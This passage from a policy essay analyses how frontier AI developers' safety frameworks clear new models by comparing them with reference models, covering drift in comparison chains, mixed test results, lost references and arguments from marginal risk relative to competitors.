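If the developer compares each model with the previous release and allows a 3-point rise, all ten releases inherit the clearance it gave to a model that scored 40%. If it compares every release with that original model instead, only the first inherits the clearance, and the second needs a fresh assessment. Ten releases would take about two years if each came as quickly as Opus 4.6 did after Opus 4.5.

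A chain of comparisons doesn't drift if it allows no tolerance and every comparison uses the same tests and conditions. If model C scores no higher than B, and B no higher than A, then C scores no higher than A. This can fail when the tests change. For example, B may have scored no higher than A on the 2025 tests, and C no higher than B on the 2026 tests, even though B and C would both have scored higher than A on the 2026 tests.

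Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy limited drift by comparing each model with the last one Anthropic had fully assessed, rather than the last one it had released. If each release had 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, the third release after the assessed model would have 3.4 times that model's effective compute. The fourth would have 5.1 times as much and would trigger a full assessment. The six-month limit could also trigger one if the measure of compute missed an improvement.

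The EU's rule probably limits drift too. If a developer used the exemptions for a model, that model has arguably not undergone the full assessment, so it could not serve as the reference for the next one. OpenAI's rule on descendants is less clear, because it doesn't specify whether OpenAI should compare a fine-tuned version of a fine-tuned model with its immediate parent or with the original model.

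Some legal and company definitions deliberately use a reference point that changes as models improve. The EU's AI Act, as quoted in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This is a reasonable way to decide which developers should have extra duties. But a model could stop meeting this definition when newer models surpass it, even though it is no less dangerous than before.

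OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal obligations, uses both a fixed and a moving reference. Its middle tier for biological and chemical weapons keeps the 2021 baseline from the Preparedness Framework. Its lowest tier covers models that offer minimal advantage over publicly available information or search engines. Because that tier gives no date, its reference moves as search engines improve.

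A frozen reference becomes less useful once the developer's flagship models are all stronger than it, because the rule then helps only with smaller models and minor updates. The developer can choose a newer reference, provided it clears that model on its own merits and not because the model is only slightly stronger than the last reference. The lack of a big jump partly reassured Greenblatt about Opus 4.5. That is reasonable evidence about one model, but relying on it for every release would bring the drift back.

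### Models with no clear order

Model B in the earlier table is better than the reference on virology questions but worse on the other two tests. When results are mixed like this, the rule requires a fresh assessment, which is safe but may be expensive. Mixed results will become more common as a developer adds tests, which gives the developer a reason to run fewer.

Averaging the scores would put the models in order, but the order depends on the weights. With equal weights, the reference averages 46.7% and Model B 46%, so Model B would inherit the clearance. If virology counts double, the reference averages 47.5% and Model B 48.75%, so Model B looks stronger. A developer who used an average would no longer be relying on order alone, because someone has to choose the weights and the average assumes that a point on one test is worth a fixed number of points on another.

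Comparing models separately for each danger avoids some of these cases. A model that is better at hacking than the reference model but worse at biology could inherit the reference model's clearance for biology and need a new assessment only for cyberattacks. The EU's rule works this way. But the developer also has to consider threats that combine the two, such as stealing restricted data from a laboratory and using it to make a pathogen.

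A threat model can also help. If sequence design is the step that has kept people from building a weapon, Model B's weaker result there may matter more than its better virology score. The developer could then treat Model B as no more dangerous, without weighing points on one test against points on another. But this relies on a judgement about how attacks work, and if the real obstacle were virology, the developer would be clearing a more dangerous model.

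### When the reference is no longer available

Side-by-side testing works only while the developer can still run the reference model. A developer can keep its own old models, along with the software needed to test them, after it stops offering them to customers. But if the reference is a rival's model, the rival may change or withdraw it.

If a reference model is about to become unusable, the developer can run a replacement alongside it. A cleared model that scores no higher than the old reference on any test can replace it without drift, though the rule then becomes stricter. A stronger replacement requires a full assessment.

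A reference can also lose its clearance, for example if better elicitation reveals a dangerous ability. The clearance of every model that relied on it is then in doubt. Under the EU's rule, the developer has six months to find another suitable reference for each of those models or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. Six months is a long time if the models are already in use and the discovery suggests an immediate danger. A developer should at least keep a list of which clearances depend on which reference, so it can quickly decide which models need urgent attention.

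### Where to stop

Comparisons between models are enough to enforce a limit once someone has chosen it. A government could ban any model stronger than a named one, and testers would only need to rank other models against it. Anthropic's rule against training models of "comparable or greater capabilities" worked like this until the company's security was ready.

Test results alone can't determine which model should be the limit. Suppose five models rank A < B < C < D < E in capability. The ranking would be the same whether all five are harmless, all five are dangerous, or the danger begins at D. To tell which is true, the developer needs evidence about harm, such as an uplift trial or a study of how attacks succeed.

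The same gap appears in the fourth step of the order-only framework. When a new model is stronger than the reference, "assess it afresh" has to mean more than comparing it with the reference again. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to show at this point that the model was unlikely to reach the company's written capability thresholds. The EU's code requires a full assessment against the developer's criteria for acceptable risk. Neither framework lets a developer use comparison alone to clear a model that is significantly more capable than the last one assessed.

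A developer that tried to avoid this judgement by allowing only small increases, such as 5 points a year, would still need a reason to believe that 5 points is safe. Whether it is safe depends on the units of the scale and on how risk rises with the score. The developer would also need to decide how many years the increases could continue.

The order-only framework therefore requires fewer absolute judgements, but still requires some. If a developer releases one flagship model and four smaller versions that are no stronger on any test, it needs one full assessment instead of five. It can spend more time on the model most likely to be dangerous.

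### Comparing with competitors

A developer may also compare the risk in a world with its model to the risk in a world without it. The difference, called marginal risk, can be low even if the model is dangerous, because attackers may be able to use a rival's model instead.

OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. Its safety advisers also consider the risk from other companies' models whenever they judge whether safeguards are sufficient.

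The last condition prevents OpenAI from having the weakest safeguards, but it sets no fixed minimum. If a rival releases a model with moderate safeguards, OpenAI can lower its own to just above that level, then lower them again if another rival releases a model with almost none. Each change might add little risk alone, so the condition on overall risk would have to cover their cumulative effect.

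OpenAI's clause may also change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks.

Anthropic bases its approach on a collective-action problem, in which no company can keep the total risk low by acting alone. If one developer pauses to improve its safeguards while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

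Anthropic's earlier policies also had exceptions for this problem, and Williams and Freund trace how those exceptions widened. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. The next version let it lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

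The main objection is that the risk from all models can rise together. For example, five companies might offer equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, and an attacker would need only one of them. Together, the models might create a 5% chance of a catastrophe each year. If one company withdrew its model, attackers would use another, and the chance would still be 5%. Each company could then truthfully claim that its marginal risk was zero.

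If the next generation of models raised the chance to 10% and the one after that to 20%, the five companies could still make the same claim once they had all caught up. A framework based only on marginal risk would let all of them continue, even though they could remove the danger by stopping together.

Marginal risk does restrain a company that is ahead. The first company to release a model that raises the chance from 5% to 10% is responsible for the whole increase until a rival matches it. Anthropic has made a commitment that applies if it has or will soon have a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and release as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.

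The argument also depends on how competitors respond. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as taking into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". But some of those risks may be avoidable if competitors react to what Anthropic does. A release may lead them to release sooner, and a pause may persuade some to wait. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's 2026 policy change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If that happened, the risk from those companies would partly result from Anthropic's decision, and Anthropic should not treat it as fixed.

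Competition can also raise standards. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and could introduce it at a similar or lower cost. It doesn't promise to delay a release in the meantime. But if all competitors with highly capable models can show that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic promises to delay its own models until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs, as far as it can tell.

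Anthropic's reply to the objection about shared risk is that it will still report absolute risk. Its policy requires it to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add relatively little to the total. If it relies partly on marginal risk to justify proceeding while industry-wide risk is high, it must also explain:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors;
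- how the comparison affected its assessment;
- what benefits it expects from continuing;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

This makes it harder for Anthropic to present a small marginal risk as evidence that its models are safe. But the company can report that the absolute risk is high and proceed anyway. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would be a more credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and that such a report would not provoke the same reaction. They also think keeping the old pause commitment and then invoking its exception would have given Anthropic an incentive to claim its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Anthropic still has some of that incentive whenever it argues from marginal risk, and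 the extra approvals only partly offset it.

Williams and Freund accept that the collective-action problem is real, but argue that this is a reason for Anthropic to push harder for regulation. A regulator could apply the same limit to all five companies in the example above, so none of them could justify proceeding by pointing to the other four. The regulator would still have to decide how much absolute risk to allow.
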